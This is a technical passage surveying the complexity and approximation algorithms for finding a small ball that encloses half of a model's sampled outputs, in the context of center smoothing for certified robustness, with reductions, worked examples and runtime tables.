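Computer scientists call the full problem Closest String. Frances and Litman (1997), in *On covering problems of codes*, proved that it is NP-hard for binary strings by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Their main tool is the "doubled vector", in which each letter appears twice in a row. Boucher, Landau and colleagues (2012), in *On Approximating String Selection Problems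 with Outliers*, use a similar encoding for clauses with two literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The reduction below combines doubled vectors with this encoding.

For n variables, the strings consist of N = n+1 pairs of letters, one for each variable and one spare. The problem is to decide whether a centre exists within distance N of all the strings. In the centre, the pair 11 should stand for "true" and 00 for "false".

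The first group of strings forces the centre to consist of such doubled pairs. It contains

- the string 01 01 … 01,
- the N strings obtained from it by changing one pair to 10, and
- the opposites of all these strings, with every 0 and 1 exchanged.

A doubled pair (00 or 11) differs from 01 and from 10 in exactly one letter, so a fully doubled centre has distance N from every string in the group. Suppose instead that u pairs of the centre are not doubled. Each of these pairs either matches the corresponding pair in a given string or differs from it in both letters. The string and its opposite can both be within distance N of the centre only if exactly u/2 of these pairs differ. Changing one of these pairs in the string changes the number that differ by one, so the condition fails for at least one of the original and changed strings, and some string in the group is further than N from the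 centre.

The second group has one string per clause. It contains 11 for each variable that occurs in the clause, 00 for each variable that occurs negated, 01 for each variable that does not occur, and 11 in the spare pair. Take a doubled centre with 11 in its spare pair and suppose it makes t of the three literals true. Each false literal adds 2 to the distance and each of the n−3 absent variables adds 1, so the distance is

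2(3 − t) + (n − 3) = n + 3 − 2t.

This distance is at most N = n+1 exactly when t is at least 1. If the spare pair is 00, the distance is 2 larger, so t must be at least 2, which also satisfies the clause. A centre within distance N of all the strings therefore exists exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses.

For the single clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", N is 4 and the clause string is 11 11 00 11. The assignment true, false, true gives the centre 11 00 11 11, which differs from the clause string in four letters and is close enough. If x₁ is also false, the centre becomes 00 00 11 11, which differs in six letters, too many. The centre 01 10 11 11 is at distance 4 from both 01 01 01 01 and 10 10 10 10 but at distance 6 from 10 01 01 01, so the first group rules it out.

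The later paper *Can You Solve Closest String Faster than Exhaustive Search?* (Abboud, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2023) shows that for binary strings of length L, no algorithm can reduce the exponent by more than a marginal amount compared with trying all 2^L centres. The result assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which a similar limit applies to satisfiability problems.

When the radius r is small, the algorithm in *An Optimal Algorithm for Binary Closest String* (Fischer and Habib, 2026) is faster. It starts from any input string, then repeatedly finds the input furthest from the current string and copies one randomly chosen differing letter from that input, until all the inputs are within distance r. The expected number of steps is at most 4^r · L², and the base 4 is optimal under the same hypothesis. 4^r is about a million at r = 10 and about 10¹⁸ at r = 30. *Running-Time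 Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) proves part of an earlier lower bound in terms of the radius under a weaker assumption. These algorithms enclose all the strings, so center smoothing would still have to choose which half to enclose.

Closest to k Strings, which asks for the smallest ball containing k of the given strings, has a PTAS, which Boucher and colleagues credit to Ma. They show that for unbounded alphabets the exponent of the input size in the running time must grow as ε shrinks, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal. They also show that the reverse problem, which fixes the radius and asks for a centre that captures as many strings as possible, has no PTAS under a standard assumption. Their proof rules out approximation within a factor of 1.001. For strings, then, the radius is easier to approximate than the number of captured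 strings, and center smoothing relaxes the radius.

### Captions, pixel masks and rankings

Captions and transcripts vary in length, so they are usually compared by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Abboud, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2021), in *On Complexity of 1-Center in Various Metrics*, credit Nicolas and Rivals with proving that finding the centre of a set of strings is NP-hard under this distance, even for binary strings. According to *Parameterized quantum algorithms for closest string problems* (2025), the reduction by Nicolas and Rivals also covers many variants that weight the edits differently, requiring only that deleting a letter always has a lower weight than replacing it and then deleting the replacement.

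For captions, the exact centre may not be desirable, because it can be any string of letters and the one with the smallest radius might be a garbled mixture of several captions. The 2021 paper argues that a string from the input often represents the others better than one constructed by an algorithm. Choosing the centre from the sample also lets the search run in polynomial time. However, it does not give β = 1 in the certificate, because different inputs produce different samples and so different lists of candidate centres.

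A segmentation model returns a set of pixels, and the Jaccard distance is defined for such sets as it is for boxes. The centre can now be any set of pixels, so four numbers no longer describe it. Bury and Schwiegelshohn (2017), in *On Finding the Jaccard Center*, prove that enclosing all the sets is NP-hard, even if each set has only two elements. They reduce from vertex cover, the problem of finding the fewest vertices that touch every edge of a graph. Each edge becomes the set of its two endpoints, and the centre is a set C of vertices. The distance from C to an edge is

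- 1 if C contains neither endpoint,
- |C|/(|C|+1) if C contains one endpoint, and
- (|C|−2)/|C| if C contains both.

The best centre is a smallest vertex cover. A centre that misses an edge has the maximal radius of 1, and among vertex covers, smaller ones have smaller radii. For example, a cover of three vertices has radius 3/4, and a cover of four has radius 4/5. The proof excludes a few graphs in which taking all the vertices would be competitive.

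These hard inputs have radii of at least 1/2. The certified output radius is at least twice that, so it is at least 1 and guarantees nothing, because the Jaccard distance never exceeds 1. The proof therefore does not show that the ball is hard to find when the masks are similar enough for a useful certificate.

Bury and Schwiegelshohn also give a PTAS for enclosing all the sets and rule out an FPTAS unless P = NP. *Polynomial Time Approximation Schemes for All 1-Center Problems* (Bury, Gentili and colleagues, 2021) extends the scheme to a family of set distances that includes Jaccard and Hamming. The extended algorithm first solves a linear programme that allows the centre to contain fractions of elements, then rounds each fraction to 0 or 1 at random. If the sets are too close together for rounding to work well, it tries many candidate centres built from small groups of input sets. The guarantees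 in both papers are for enclosing all the sets and do not automatically extend to enclosing only the best half.

If the output may consist of non-negative real numbers, the full problem, in which the ball must contain every sample, becomes easy again. The continuous Jaccard similarity of two vectors is the sum of their coordinatewise minima divided by the sum of their coordinatewise maxima. Requiring this similarity to be at least 1−r is a convex condition on the centre, and Bury and Schwiegelshohn note that the centre problem can then be solved in polynomial time. A segmentation model that may return grey values instead of a strict mask therefore avoids one source of hardness. It still has to choose which half of the samples to enclose, and that problem seems to have neither a published hardness proof nor a fast exact algorithm.

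Rankings, such as lists of search results, are often compared by the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite order. Another measure, the Cayley distance, is the fewest swaps of two items needed to turn one ranking into the other. Bury and Schwiegelshohn cite earlier proofs that finding the centre is hard under both distances.

### From all the points to half of them

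If enclosing all n points is hard, enclosing half is usually hard too. The reduction adds n−1 copies of a point that is more than 2r away from every original point. A ball with at least half of the resulting 2n−1 points must contain at least n of them, so it includes at least one original point. If its radius is r, it cannot also contain the distant point, so it must contain all n original points. An algorithm that decides whether a ball of radius r can enclose half of the points would therefore also decide whether one can enclose all the original points.

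Some spaces have no such distant point. In the reduction for Closest String, r is N and the strings have length 2N, so no two of them are more than 2r apart. We can create a distant string by appending 2N+1 zeros to each original string and making the distant string end in 2N+1 ones. Under edit distance, a long enough string is distant from all the others. For rankings, we can append a block of new items and reverse the block in the distant ranking.

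Lengthening cannot help with the Jaccard distance, which never exceeds 1, but a very large set has the same effect. If a centre C is within distance r of a set X, each of the two sets has at least 1−r times as many elements as the other. A ball of radius r that contains a two-element set therefore cannot contain a set with more than 2/(1−r)² elements. In the vertex cover reduction, r is c/(c+1) for a cover of c vertices, so a set with more than 2(c+1)² new elements is too large to share such a ball with a two-element set. This makes the half problem NP-hard for all four kinds of output.

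The table gives the complexity of both problems and the approximation factor that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee for half of the points. Kumar and Goldstein's algorithm guarantees a factor of 2 for every metric.

| Output | Distance | Enclosing all points | Enclosing half | Known factor for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class label | 0 if equal, 1 if not | Polynomial | Polynomial | 1 |
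| Node of a given graph | Path length | Polynomial | Polynomial | 1 |
| Real number | Absolute difference | Polynomial | Polynomial, by sorting | 1 |
| Box | Jaccard | Polynomial | Polynomial, but about n⁴ regions | 1 (2 at lower cost) |
| Long vector | Euclidean | Polynomial | NP-hard | 1+ε |
| Long vector | ℓ∞ | Polynomial | NP-hard | 2, optimal unless P = NP |
| Long vector or image | ℓ1 or total variation | Polynomial | NP-hard | 2 |
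| Non-negative vector | Continuous Jaccard | Polynomial | No proof of hardness known | 2 |
| String of fixed length | Hamming | NP-hard | NP-hard | 1+ε |
| Caption or transcript | Edit distance | NP-hard | NP-hard | 2 |
| Pixel mask or other set | Jaccard | NP-hard | NP-hard | 2 |
| Ranking | Kendall tau | NP-hard | NP-hard | 2 |

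## How does the factor-two approximation work?

Kumar and Goldstein avoid the hard search by allowing only the sampled outputs as centres. With n samples there are just n balls to compare:

1. Run the base model on n noisy copies of the input and keep all the outputs.
2. Compute the distance between every two outputs.
3. For each output, sort its distances to all n outputs, including the zero distance to itself, and take the one in position n/2, rounded up. This median distance is the radius of the smallest ball around that output that contains at least half of the sample.
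4. Return the output with the smallest median distance.

Take again the eight numbers from the sorting example: 12, 14, 17, 19, 31, 33, 36 and 40. A ball must contain four of them, so the median distance is the fourth smallest:

| Output | Four smallest distances | Median distance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0, 2, 5, 7 | 7 |
| 14 | 0, 2, 3, 5 | 5 |
| 17 | 0, 2, 3, 5 | 5 |
| 19 | 0, 2, 5, 7 | 7 |
| 31 | 0, 2, 5, 9 | 9 |
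| 33 | 0, 2, 3, 7 | 7 |
| 36 | 0, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 0, 4, 7, 9 | 9 |

The best ball has centre 15.5 and radius 3.5. The best sampled centres need radius 5, about 1.43 times as large. Three outputs tie at this radius, and one of them, 36, belongs to the other group. Because the rule may return 36, it approximates the radius of the best ball but not necessarily its position.

### Why the radius at most doubles

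Let z be the centre of the smallest ball that contains half of the sample, and r its radius. The centre z can be anywhere in the output space. Pick any sampled output c inside this ball. For every other output y in the ball, the triangle inequality gives

d(c, y) ≤ d(c, z) + d(z, y) ≤ r + r = 2r.

A ball of radius 2r around c therefore contains everything in the smallest ball, which contains at least half of the sample. So the median distance of c is at most 2r. The algorithm returns the output with the smallest median distance, which can't be larger than that of c and so is also at most 2r.

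*Locating a Small Cluster Privately* (Nissim, Stemmer and Vadhan, 2016) calls this algorithm "trivial" and proves the bound in two sentences, for a ball that must contain any given number of points. The proof uses only the symmetry of the distance and the triangle inequality, not coordinates, midpoints or the dimension of the space, so it works for pixel masks, captions and rankings as well as for vectors.

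Some distances satisfy only a relaxed triangle inequality, d(a, c) ≤ γ(d(a, b) + d(b, c)) for a constant γ above 1. The same steps then give a factor of 2γ, which is four for squared Euclidean distance, where γ = 2. Outputs at −1 and 1 show that the error can reach this factor, since the squared distance from 0 to each of them is 1 but the squared distance between them is 4.

The proof also gives a more precise bound. If c lies at distance δ from the best centre z, a ball of radius r + δ around c contains every output in the smallest ball, so the factor is at most 1 + δ/r. One sampled output near z is therefore enough for a good result. The bound reaches two only if all the outputs in the smallest ball lie on its surface.

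### Cases that reach the factor two

The factor can be exactly two even on the real line. Suppose the outputs are −1, −1, 1, 1, 100, 200, 300 and 400. The smallest ball containing half of them has centre 0 and radius 1. From either −1 or 1, the four smallest distances are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so the median distance is 2. The distant outputs give much larger radii, so no rule for choosing among the sampled outputs can achieve a radius below 2. The loss comes entirely from restricting the centre to the sample, since without that restriction, sorting the outputs would be enough to find the exact ball on a line.

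This example also shows why the median for each output must include its zero distance to itself. Without that zero, the output −1 has seven distances, and the middle one is 101 because only three other outputs are nearby. The smallest median is 99, for the outputs at 1, although a radius of 2 is enough. With thousands of samples, the extra zero rarely matters.

On the line, the bad case occurs only when the samples form two tight clumps with nothing between them. With graph distances, it can occur without clumps, as in the earlier example of a model that returns the neighbours of a hub node but never the hub. Drawing more samples doesn't help in that example. Even if the star has thousands of outer nodes and the model returns a different one every time, a ball centred on any sample must have twice the radius of the ball around the hub to cover the other samples.

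Speech recognition could produce something similar. Suppose the correct transcript has 40 letters and the model gets exactly one letter wrong on each noisy copy, at a random position. Under Hamming distance, the correct transcript is at distance 1 from every output. Two outputs are at distance 2 from each other unless their errors are at the same position, which happens for only about one pair in 40. The smallest ball is centred on the correct transcript, but the algorithm has to return one of the faulty outputs.

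### Why high-dimensional vectors come out near √2

Such a star cannot exist in Euclidean space with three or more outputs, because every pair would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the hub. The nearest Euclidean equivalent places each of n outputs one unit along its own axis. *Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails* (Hsu and Sabato, 2013) computes the smallest ball around these points for a different purpose. Its radius is √((n−1)/n), which is almost 1 for large n, while any two of the points are √2 apart. The best ball centred on a sampled output therefore has a radius about √2, or 1.41, times the smallest possible.

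Gaussian outputs in high dimensions behave similarly. Suppose a model returns a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 coordinates, and each coordinate varies independently around its mean with standard deviation 1. The distance from an output to the mean is close to √3072, about 55.4. The difference between two outputs has twice the variance in every coordinate, so the distance between them is close to √6144, about 78.4.

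The algorithm can choose an output closer to the mean, but this helps little because the outputs' distances from the mean have a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Even the closest of 10,000 outputs is about 52.7 from the mean. That output's median distance to the sample is about 76.5, or 1.38 times the radius of the ball around the mean, which is very nearly the smallest ball.

The value √2 is typical but not guaranteed, as the example on the line shows. In any set of points in a Euclidean ball of radius r, at least one point has a root-mean-square distance of at most √2·r to the set. In the example on the line, the distances from −1 to the points in the smallest ball are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Their root mean square is √2, but a ball centered at −1 needs radius 2 to contain all four points. When all the distances are nearly equal, as in the Gaussian case, the furthest point is hardly further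 away than the average one.

### When the result is exact

The algorithm finds the smallest radius whenever a best centre is among the sampled outputs. With class labels this is always so.

For other discrete outputs, whether the samples include the best centre depends on how often the model returns it. An output with a probability of 0.1% has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being missing from 10,000 samples, but a 37% chance of being missing from 1,000.

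### The cost of comparing every pair

There are n(n−1)/2 pairs of outputs, so the default of n = 10,000 requires about 50 million distances. Doubling n roughly quadruples this number. For the face detector, Kumar and Goldstein use 5,000 samples, which gives 12.5 million pairs. These take little computation because each Jaccard distance between two boxes needs only a few arithmetic operations, whereas the total variation distance between two images involves every pixel.

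Memory can be a tighter limit than time. The algorithm compares each output with all the others, so it cannot process the outputs in batches and discard each batch as it goes. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values and takes about 200 kilobytes at four bytes per value, so ten thousand images take about 2 gigabytes. A perceptual distance, which compares images by their activations in a neural network, may need even more memory if the program stores the activations.

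The later step that computes the certificate avoids this problem, even with up to a million samples, because the centre is already fixed. The program computes only the distance from each new output to the centre and can then discard the output.

### Smooth-HD: thirty candidates instead of ten thousand

The factor-two proof holds for every sampled output inside the smallest ball, and that ball contains at least half of the sample, so there is no need to try all n outputs as centres. Kumar and Goldstein use this in Smooth-HD, their variant for high-dimensional outputs.

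Smooth-HD first draws about 30 outputs as candidate centres. It then draws a separate sample of n outputs in batches and computes the distance from each candidate to each output. After the last batch, it returns the candidate with the smallest median distance to the separate sample. With 30 candidates and n = 10,000, this takes 300,000 distances instead of 50 million. Memory holds only the candidates, the current batch and the distances computed so far. In an experiment with an image generator trained on ImageNet, Kumar and Goldstein use 2,000 samples in batches of 150. With 30 candidates, that means 180 images in memory instead of 2,000, and 60,000 distances instead of about two million.

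The price is a small chance that all the candidates are bad. Consider the smallest ball that contains slightly more than half of the probability of the output distribution. Each candidate misses this ball with a probability below 1/2, independently of the others. The probability that all 30 miss it is therefore less than

(1/2)³⁰ = 1/1,073,741,824 ≈ 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

This is why Kumar and Goldstein state that at least one candidate lands in the ball with probability above 1 − 10⁻⁹. Thirty is the smallest number of candidates for which this calculation gives a failure probability below 10⁻⁹, since 2⁻²⁹ is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹. Ten more candidates would reduce the failure probability by a factor of about a thousand. The number of candidates needed does not depend on the dimension of the outputs or on n.

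If at least half of the separate sample lands in the ball, which is very likely, any candidate inside the ball has a median distance to that sample of at most twice the ball's radius. The algorithm doesn't have to identify which candidates are inside, because it returns one from outside only if its median distance is no larger. Kumar and Goldstein leave the probability of 10⁻⁹ out of their final guarantee, but this makes no practical difference because they already allow this step to fail with a probability of 0.005, about five million times as large.

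Smooth-HD has the same worst-case factor as the full search, but it can miss a good centre that the model rarely outputs. Suppose a model returns −1 and 1 with a probability of 25% each, 0 with a probability of 1%, and widely scattered values otherwise. A ball of radius 1 around 0 contains 51% of the outputs, while a ball around −1 or 1 needs radius 2 to contain as many. A sample of 10,000 almost certainly includes 0, but 30 candidates include it only 26% of the time. Otherwise, Smooth-HD returns a centre that needs twice the radius.

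Using few candidates may increase the radius much less for high-dimensional outputs, for which Kumar and Goldstein designed the variant. In the Gaussian example with 3,072 coordinates, the ball centred on the best of 30 candidates has about 1.40 times the radius of the ball around the mean, compared with 1.38 times for the best of 10,000. All the outputs are almost equally far from the mean, so no candidate is a much better centre than the others.

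### The same rule in statistics

Kumar and Goldstein present the rule as a simple approximation, without citing earlier uses. Statisticians had already used it to combine several estimates of the same quantity. Hsu and Sabato trace a similar technique to a 1983 textbook by Nemirovsky and Yudin. The textbook's version requires the user to know in advance how accurate each estimate is.

The approximation starts from median-of-means, which splits the data into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. A rare, enormous value can ruin an ordinary average, but here it spoils only the average of its own group. This works for single numbers, but vectors and matrices have no obvious median. Hsu and Sabato instead find, for each group's estimate, the smallest ball centered on it that contains more than half of all the estimates. They return the estimate with the smallest ball.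 Like Kumar and Goldstein, they note that a pseudometric is sufficient. They apply the rule to problems such as linear regression and covariance matrix estimation.

If each of k independent estimates is within ε of the true value with probability at least 2/3, the estimate selected by Hsu and Sabato's method is within 3ε of it with probability at least 1 − e^(−k/18). This bound requires 373 estimates to reduce the failure probability to 10⁻⁹, whereas Smooth-HD needs 30 candidates. Smooth-HD needs only one good candidate because it tests them all on a large separate sample, whereas Hsu and Sabato's method compares the estimates only with one another and so needs a majority of them to be good.

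Hsu and Sabato also compare the rule with a familiar alternative, which returns the point with the smallest sum of distances to the others. On the eight numbers in the table, this alternative returns 19 or 31, the inner edges of the two groups. Scattered points affect a sum more than a median, so the guarantees differ. If 55% of the points lie within ε of a target, the point with the smallest median distance is within 3ε of the target in any metric space, but the best general bound for the point with the smallest sum is 12ε. This bound improves as the share of nearby points grows, but is never better than 3ε.

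### The same rule in private data analysis

Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2007), in *Smooth sensitivity and sampling in private data analysis*, use almost the same centre for differential privacy, which requires that no single person's record noticeably affects a published result. Their method runs an ordinary analysis on m small random samples of a database. It then draws a ball around each of the m outputs, just large enough to contain a required number of outputs, and selects the output with the smallest ball. They call this point the "center of attention". They first allow the centre to be anywhere in the space, then restrict it to the outputs because the unrestricted centre may be too hard to compute.

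The ball must contain slightly more than half of the outputs. If one person's record can affect at most s of the m outputs, the required number is (m + s)/2 + 1, which is 5,051 for m = 10,000 and s = 100. When one person's record changes, up to 100 outputs change. The old and new balls each contain at least 4,951 of the 9,900 unchanged outputs, which is more than half, so they share at least one output. The centre therefore moves by no more than the sum of the two radii.

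Center smoothing relies on the same overlap, with an attacker's perturbation in place of a changed record. The private method adds random noise, scaled to how far the centre could move, to hide the effect of any one record. Center smoothing instead bounds the movement and reports that bound as the certificate, which is 3R rather than 2R with sample-centred balls.

Nissim, Stemmer and Vadhan point out that the 2007 method selects an almost random centre when the outputs form several small groups and none of them has a majority. Their algorithm can privately find a group that contains much less than half of the points, but it works only in Euclidean space, and the ball it finds may be larger than the smallest one by a factor that grows with √(log n). Center smoothing could not use such small groups even without the privacy requirement, because two balls that each contain less than half of the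 outputs need not overlap.

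## Can a factor below two be reached, and at what price?

In Euclidean space, polynomial-time algorithms can reach any factor above 1, but the known ones soon become too slow as the factor approaches 1. An algorithm that centres its ball on a sampled output cannot guarantee a factor below 2, as the example with outputs at −1 and 1 showed. To do better, an algorithm has to construct new centres, which takes more than a table of distances. It can average vectors, for example, but not captions. Even for vectors, guaranteeing a factor below 2 is NP-hard under the ℓ∞ distance.

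### Building a centre from a few points

Suppose first that the ball must contain every point. *Approximating Smallest Enclosing Balls with Applications to Machine Learning* (Nielsen and Nock, 2009) describes a short method for this case, found by Bădoiu and Clarkson. The centre starts at any of the points. In round i, counting from 1, the algorithm finds the point farthest from the current centre and moves the centre towards it by 1/(i+1) of the distance. With these step sizes, the centre is always the average of the starting point and all the points chosen so far.

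Take the points (5, 0), (−3, 4) and (−3, −4). All three are at distance 5 from the origin, which is the centre of their smallest ball. If the algorithm starts at (5, 0) and settles ties in favour of (−3, 4), it proceeds as follows:

| Round | Farthest point | New centre | Radius needed from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (5, 0) | 8.94 |
| 1 | (−3, 4) | (1, 2) | 7.21 |
| 2 | (−3, −4) | (−0.33, 0) | 5.33 |
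| 3 | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | 5.66 |
| 4 | (−3, 4) | (0.2, 0.8) | 5.77 |
| 5 | (−3, −4) | (−0.33, 0) | 5.33 |
| 6 | (5, 0) | (0.43, 0) | 5.27 |

After six rounds the radius is about 5% above the optimum. The radius sometimes rises from one round to the next, so a program should store the best centre found so far. The general guarantee is a radius within a factor of 1+ε of the optimum after 1/ε² rounds, which for six rounds is a factor of only 1.41.

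A variant of the method needs fewer rounds. In each round, it adds the farthest point to a collection and computes the smallest ball around that collection, instead of taking shorter and shorter steps. After about 2/ε rounds, the collection is a core-set, meaning that its smallest ball, enlarged by the factor 1+ε, contains all the points. For ε = 0.1, about 20 points are enough, regardless of the dimension or the total number of points. Ding (2023) proves in *Sublinear Time Algorithms for Several Geometric Optimization (With Outliers) Problems* that the collection need be only slightly larger if the intermediate balls are computed approximately. The construction is related to the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a general method for convex optimization (*Coresets and Sketches*, 2016).

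The smallest possible core-sets are about half that size. According to *Approximate Cech Complexes in Low and High Dimensions* (2013), Bădoiu and Clarkson proved that a core-set of 1/ε points, rounded up, always exists and that some point sets need that many. The earlier example of points placed one unit along separate axes shows how a few points can give a good approximation. The average of m of them lies √(1 + 1/m) from each of the others, so using the average of ten points as the centre lowers the factor from 1.41 to 1.05.

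### Trying every small group of outputs

Moving towards the farthest point is a bad idea when the ball may leave out half of the points, because the farthest point may well be an outlier. If (100, 0) is added to the three points in the example, the first step moves the centre to (52.5, 0). But the best half still has a small core-set, and an algorithm can try every small group of outputs even when the best half is unknown.

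The PTAS by Shenmaier takes time of order n^(1/ε²+1) · d, where d is the dimension. A short averaging argument leads to a scheme with the same running time. Suppose the smallest ball containing half of the sample has centre z and radius r. The centre lies in the convex hull of the points on the ball's surface, so it is a weighted average of them. If we draw m of these points at random, using the weights as probabilities and allowing repeats, each draw has mean z and lies at distance r from z. The average of the m draws therefore has an expected squared distance of r²/m from z, so some choice of m points has an average within r/√m of z. A ball of radius r(1 + 1/√m) around that average contains everything in the original ball.

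An algorithm that tries all groups of m outputs finds this choice or a better one. Setting m = 1/ε² gives the factor 1+ε. There are at most n^m groups, and each requires computing n distances between vectors with d coordinates, which gives the running time above.

For ε = 1, the groups are single outputs, the cost is n²d, and the scheme is the factor-two rule. For ε = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the formula gives 10²⁰ · d. The order of the points in a group does not matter, which reduces the number of distances to about 4 × 10¹⁸:

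| Outputs averaged | Guaranteed factor | Distances for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 1.71 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | 1.50 | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 100 | 1.10 | about 10²⁴⁶ |

The dimension matters less than the formula suggests, because the program needs the coordinates only once, to compute all pairwise distances. The squared distance from the midpoint of p and q to an output y is then ½‖p−y‖² + ½‖q−y‖² − ¼‖p−q‖², and larger groups have a similar formula. At a trillion such evaluations per second, a single input would take half a second for all pairs, 28 minutes for all triples and seven weeks for all groups of four. Pairs may be feasible, but they lower the guarantee only from 3R to 2.71R.

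Shenmaier later found a shorter list of candidates for small ε. For every possible centre, the list contains a substitute that is at most 1+ε times as far from each sampled point. *Linear-Size Universal Discretization of Geometric Center-Based Problems in Fixed Dimensions* (Shenmaier, 2021) reports that the list's length is of order n to a power, where the exponent is log₂(2/ε)/ε rounded up. At ε = 0.1 the exponent is 44 instead of 100, but at ε = 0.5 it is still 4. In the worst case, any such list needs at least order n⁷ candidates for ε = 0.01, although an algorithm that looks only for the best centre might avoid this limit.

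Under ℓ∞, the lists can be exponentially long for every ε below 1. Suppose the sample consists of the two points one unit from the origin on each axis. A centre whose coordinates are all ½ or −½ is at distance ½ from one of the two points on every axis. A substitute must be less than 1 away from the same points, so its coordinates must have the same signs as the original's. Each combination of signs therefore needs its own candidate, so n points in n/2 dimensions require 2^(n/2) candidates.

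### Outputs with few coordinates

If a model returns only the position of a landmark in a photograph, its outputs are points in the plane and the exact ball can be computed quickly. *Fast Algorithms for Computing the Smallest k-Enclosing Disc* (Har-Peled and Mazumdar, 2005) gives an algorithm that finds it in expected time of order nk. With n = 10,000 and k = 5,000, that is about 50 million steps, roughly the number of distances the factor-two rule requires. The paper also gives an approximation whose running time is linear in n.

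For any norm, including ℓ∞, and any fixed number of coordinates, Shenmaier constructs a list of candidate centres whose length is proportional to n. The sampled output nearest to a possible centre p can already replace p with a factor of 2. This factor improves to 1+ε unless p lies in the region between two samples, close to both compared with the distance between them. Only these regions need extra candidates, and small balls can cover each one, though the number of balls grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. This could work for face detectors, since a box has only four coordinates, if the user compared boxes by the largest shift of any edge instead of the Jaccard distance.

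### Random choices and a slightly smaller share

For long vectors, random choices can replace much of the exhaustive search if the ball may contain slightly fewer points. Ding gives an algorithm for any share of outliers. With half of the points as outliers, it finds a ball whose radius is at most 1+ε times that of the smallest half-enclosing ball, but which may contain only a share ½ − δ of the points. One run works like this:

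1. Pick a random output as the first member of a collection.
2. Compute the approximate centre of the smallest ball around the collection.
3. Find the outputs farthest from this centre, as many as make up a share ½ + δ of the sample. Record the radius that contains the rest.
4. Add one of these far outputs, chosen at random, to the collection, and return to step 2.
5. After 2/ε + 1 rounds, return the centre with the smallest recorded radius.

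The best half leaves out only half of the sample, so at least a fraction δ of the sample is in the best half and far from the centre. A random choice in step 4 therefore comes from the best half with probability at least δ/(½ + δ). If every choice does, the collection grows as it would if the core-set method were run on the best half alone, unaffected by the outliers.

This is unlikely in any one run, so the algorithm needs many runs. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, each of the five rounds succeeds with probability 1/11, and the first output is in the best half with probability ½. About one run in 322,000 therefore succeeds. About 1.7 million runs keep the probability that all of them fail below 0.005, the limit Kumar and Goldstein set for this step. With 10,000 samples, these runs compute 8.5 × 10¹⁰ distances, 1,700 times as many as comparing all pairs but far fewer than trying all groups of four.

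The expected number of runs rises steeply for smaller δ or ε. With δ = 0.01, one run in 690 million succeeds. With δ = 0.05 but ε = 0.1, about one in 10²² does. Ding also has a version that examines only small random subsets of the points in each round, so its running time does not depend on n. It would be a poor choice for center smoothing, because its success probability per round in the first example drops from 1/11 to 1/153, and 10,000 samples are already few.

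### Can the slack absorb the shortfall?

The robustness proof relies on two balls overlapping. It still works when one ball contains less than half of the outputs, as long as the other contains enough to make up for it. If the ball at the perturbed input x′ contains at least ½ − δ of the outputs there, the ball of radius R around the clean output must contain more than ½ + δ of them. The two shares then add up to more than 1, so the balls overlap and the centre moves by at most (2+ε)R.

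To keep a share of ½ + δ of the outputs after the attack, the ball must contain a larger share at the clean input. With ε1/σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the Gaussian bound requires 73.4% instead of 69.2%. For many models this will increase R only a little. But if a detector boxes the left face on 72% of noisy copies and the right face on the rest, R must grow until the ball includes boxes around the right face, which makes the certificate vacuous.

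Center smoothing already has such a margin, the slack Δ, to absorb sampling error. The slack can also absorb δ if it is large enough for both. For one fixed ball and 10,000 samples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error to about 0.017 with a failure probability of 0.005. A slack of 0.05 would leave room for δ = 0.03 but not for 0.05. At δ = 0.03 and ε = 0.5, Ding's algorithm succeeds about once in 3.4 million runs. So the slack can cover the shortfall in principle, but keeping Δ small takes more computing time.

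Zheng and Tan (2025), in *Smallest Intersecting and Enclosing Balls*, approximate the smallest ball that touches every object in a set of convex objects, such as polytopes or ellipsoids, in high dimensions. Because the ball must touch every object, their algorithm does not solve the problem of choosing which half to enclose. No substantially faster scheme for that problem seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

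### Exact search

The branch-and-bound method of Cavaleiro and Alizadeh searches a tree in which every path from the root to a leaf is a set of k points. With five points and k = 3, the tree has ten leaves. The method discards a set of points as soon as its ball is too large. It computes the ball at a node by starting from the ball at the node above, which usually needs only one or two corrections. The list of nodes waiting for further search never has more entries than the number of points the ball may leave out, so memory is not a problem.

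Cavaleiro and Alizadeh tested the method on artificial data, using MATLAB on an ordinary PC. These are averages over ten data sets each:

| Points | Dimension | Distribution | Points to enclose | Nodes explored | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | Exponential | 55 | 15,183 | 13 seconds |
| 100 | 10 | Normal | 55 | 43,179 | 41 seconds |
| 100 | 10 | Uniform in a ball | 55 | 2.8 million | 45 minutes |
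| 1,000 | 2 | Normal | 250 | 717,512 | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2 | Ring | 750 | 25 million | 5.4 hours |
| 1,000 | 10 | Normal | 900 | 451 million | 6.7 days |
| 10,000 | 10 | Ball with 100 outliers | 9,900 | 43,012 | 8 minutes |

There are about 6 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 55 points out of 100, but pruning let the program examine only 43,179 nodes for normal data. Gurobi, a general-purpose commercial solver, could not solve any of the 1,000-point problems within 100,000 seconds.

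Even so, the method is far from what center smoothing needs. The only tests with 10,000 points leave out at most 1% of them, and the ten-dimensional tests that come closest to leaving out half have only 100 points. With 100 samples, Hoeffding's bound on the sampling error is 0.17, so a ball containing half of the sample might contain only a third of the model's outputs. The search is slowest when many subsets have balls of nearly the same size, as happens when points are spread evenly in a ball. It would probably be slow for the same reason on high-dimensional outputs whose pairwise distances are similar. The exact optimum also matters least in these cases, because many other subsets with half the points have balls almost as small.

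### Measuring and improving a ball at hand

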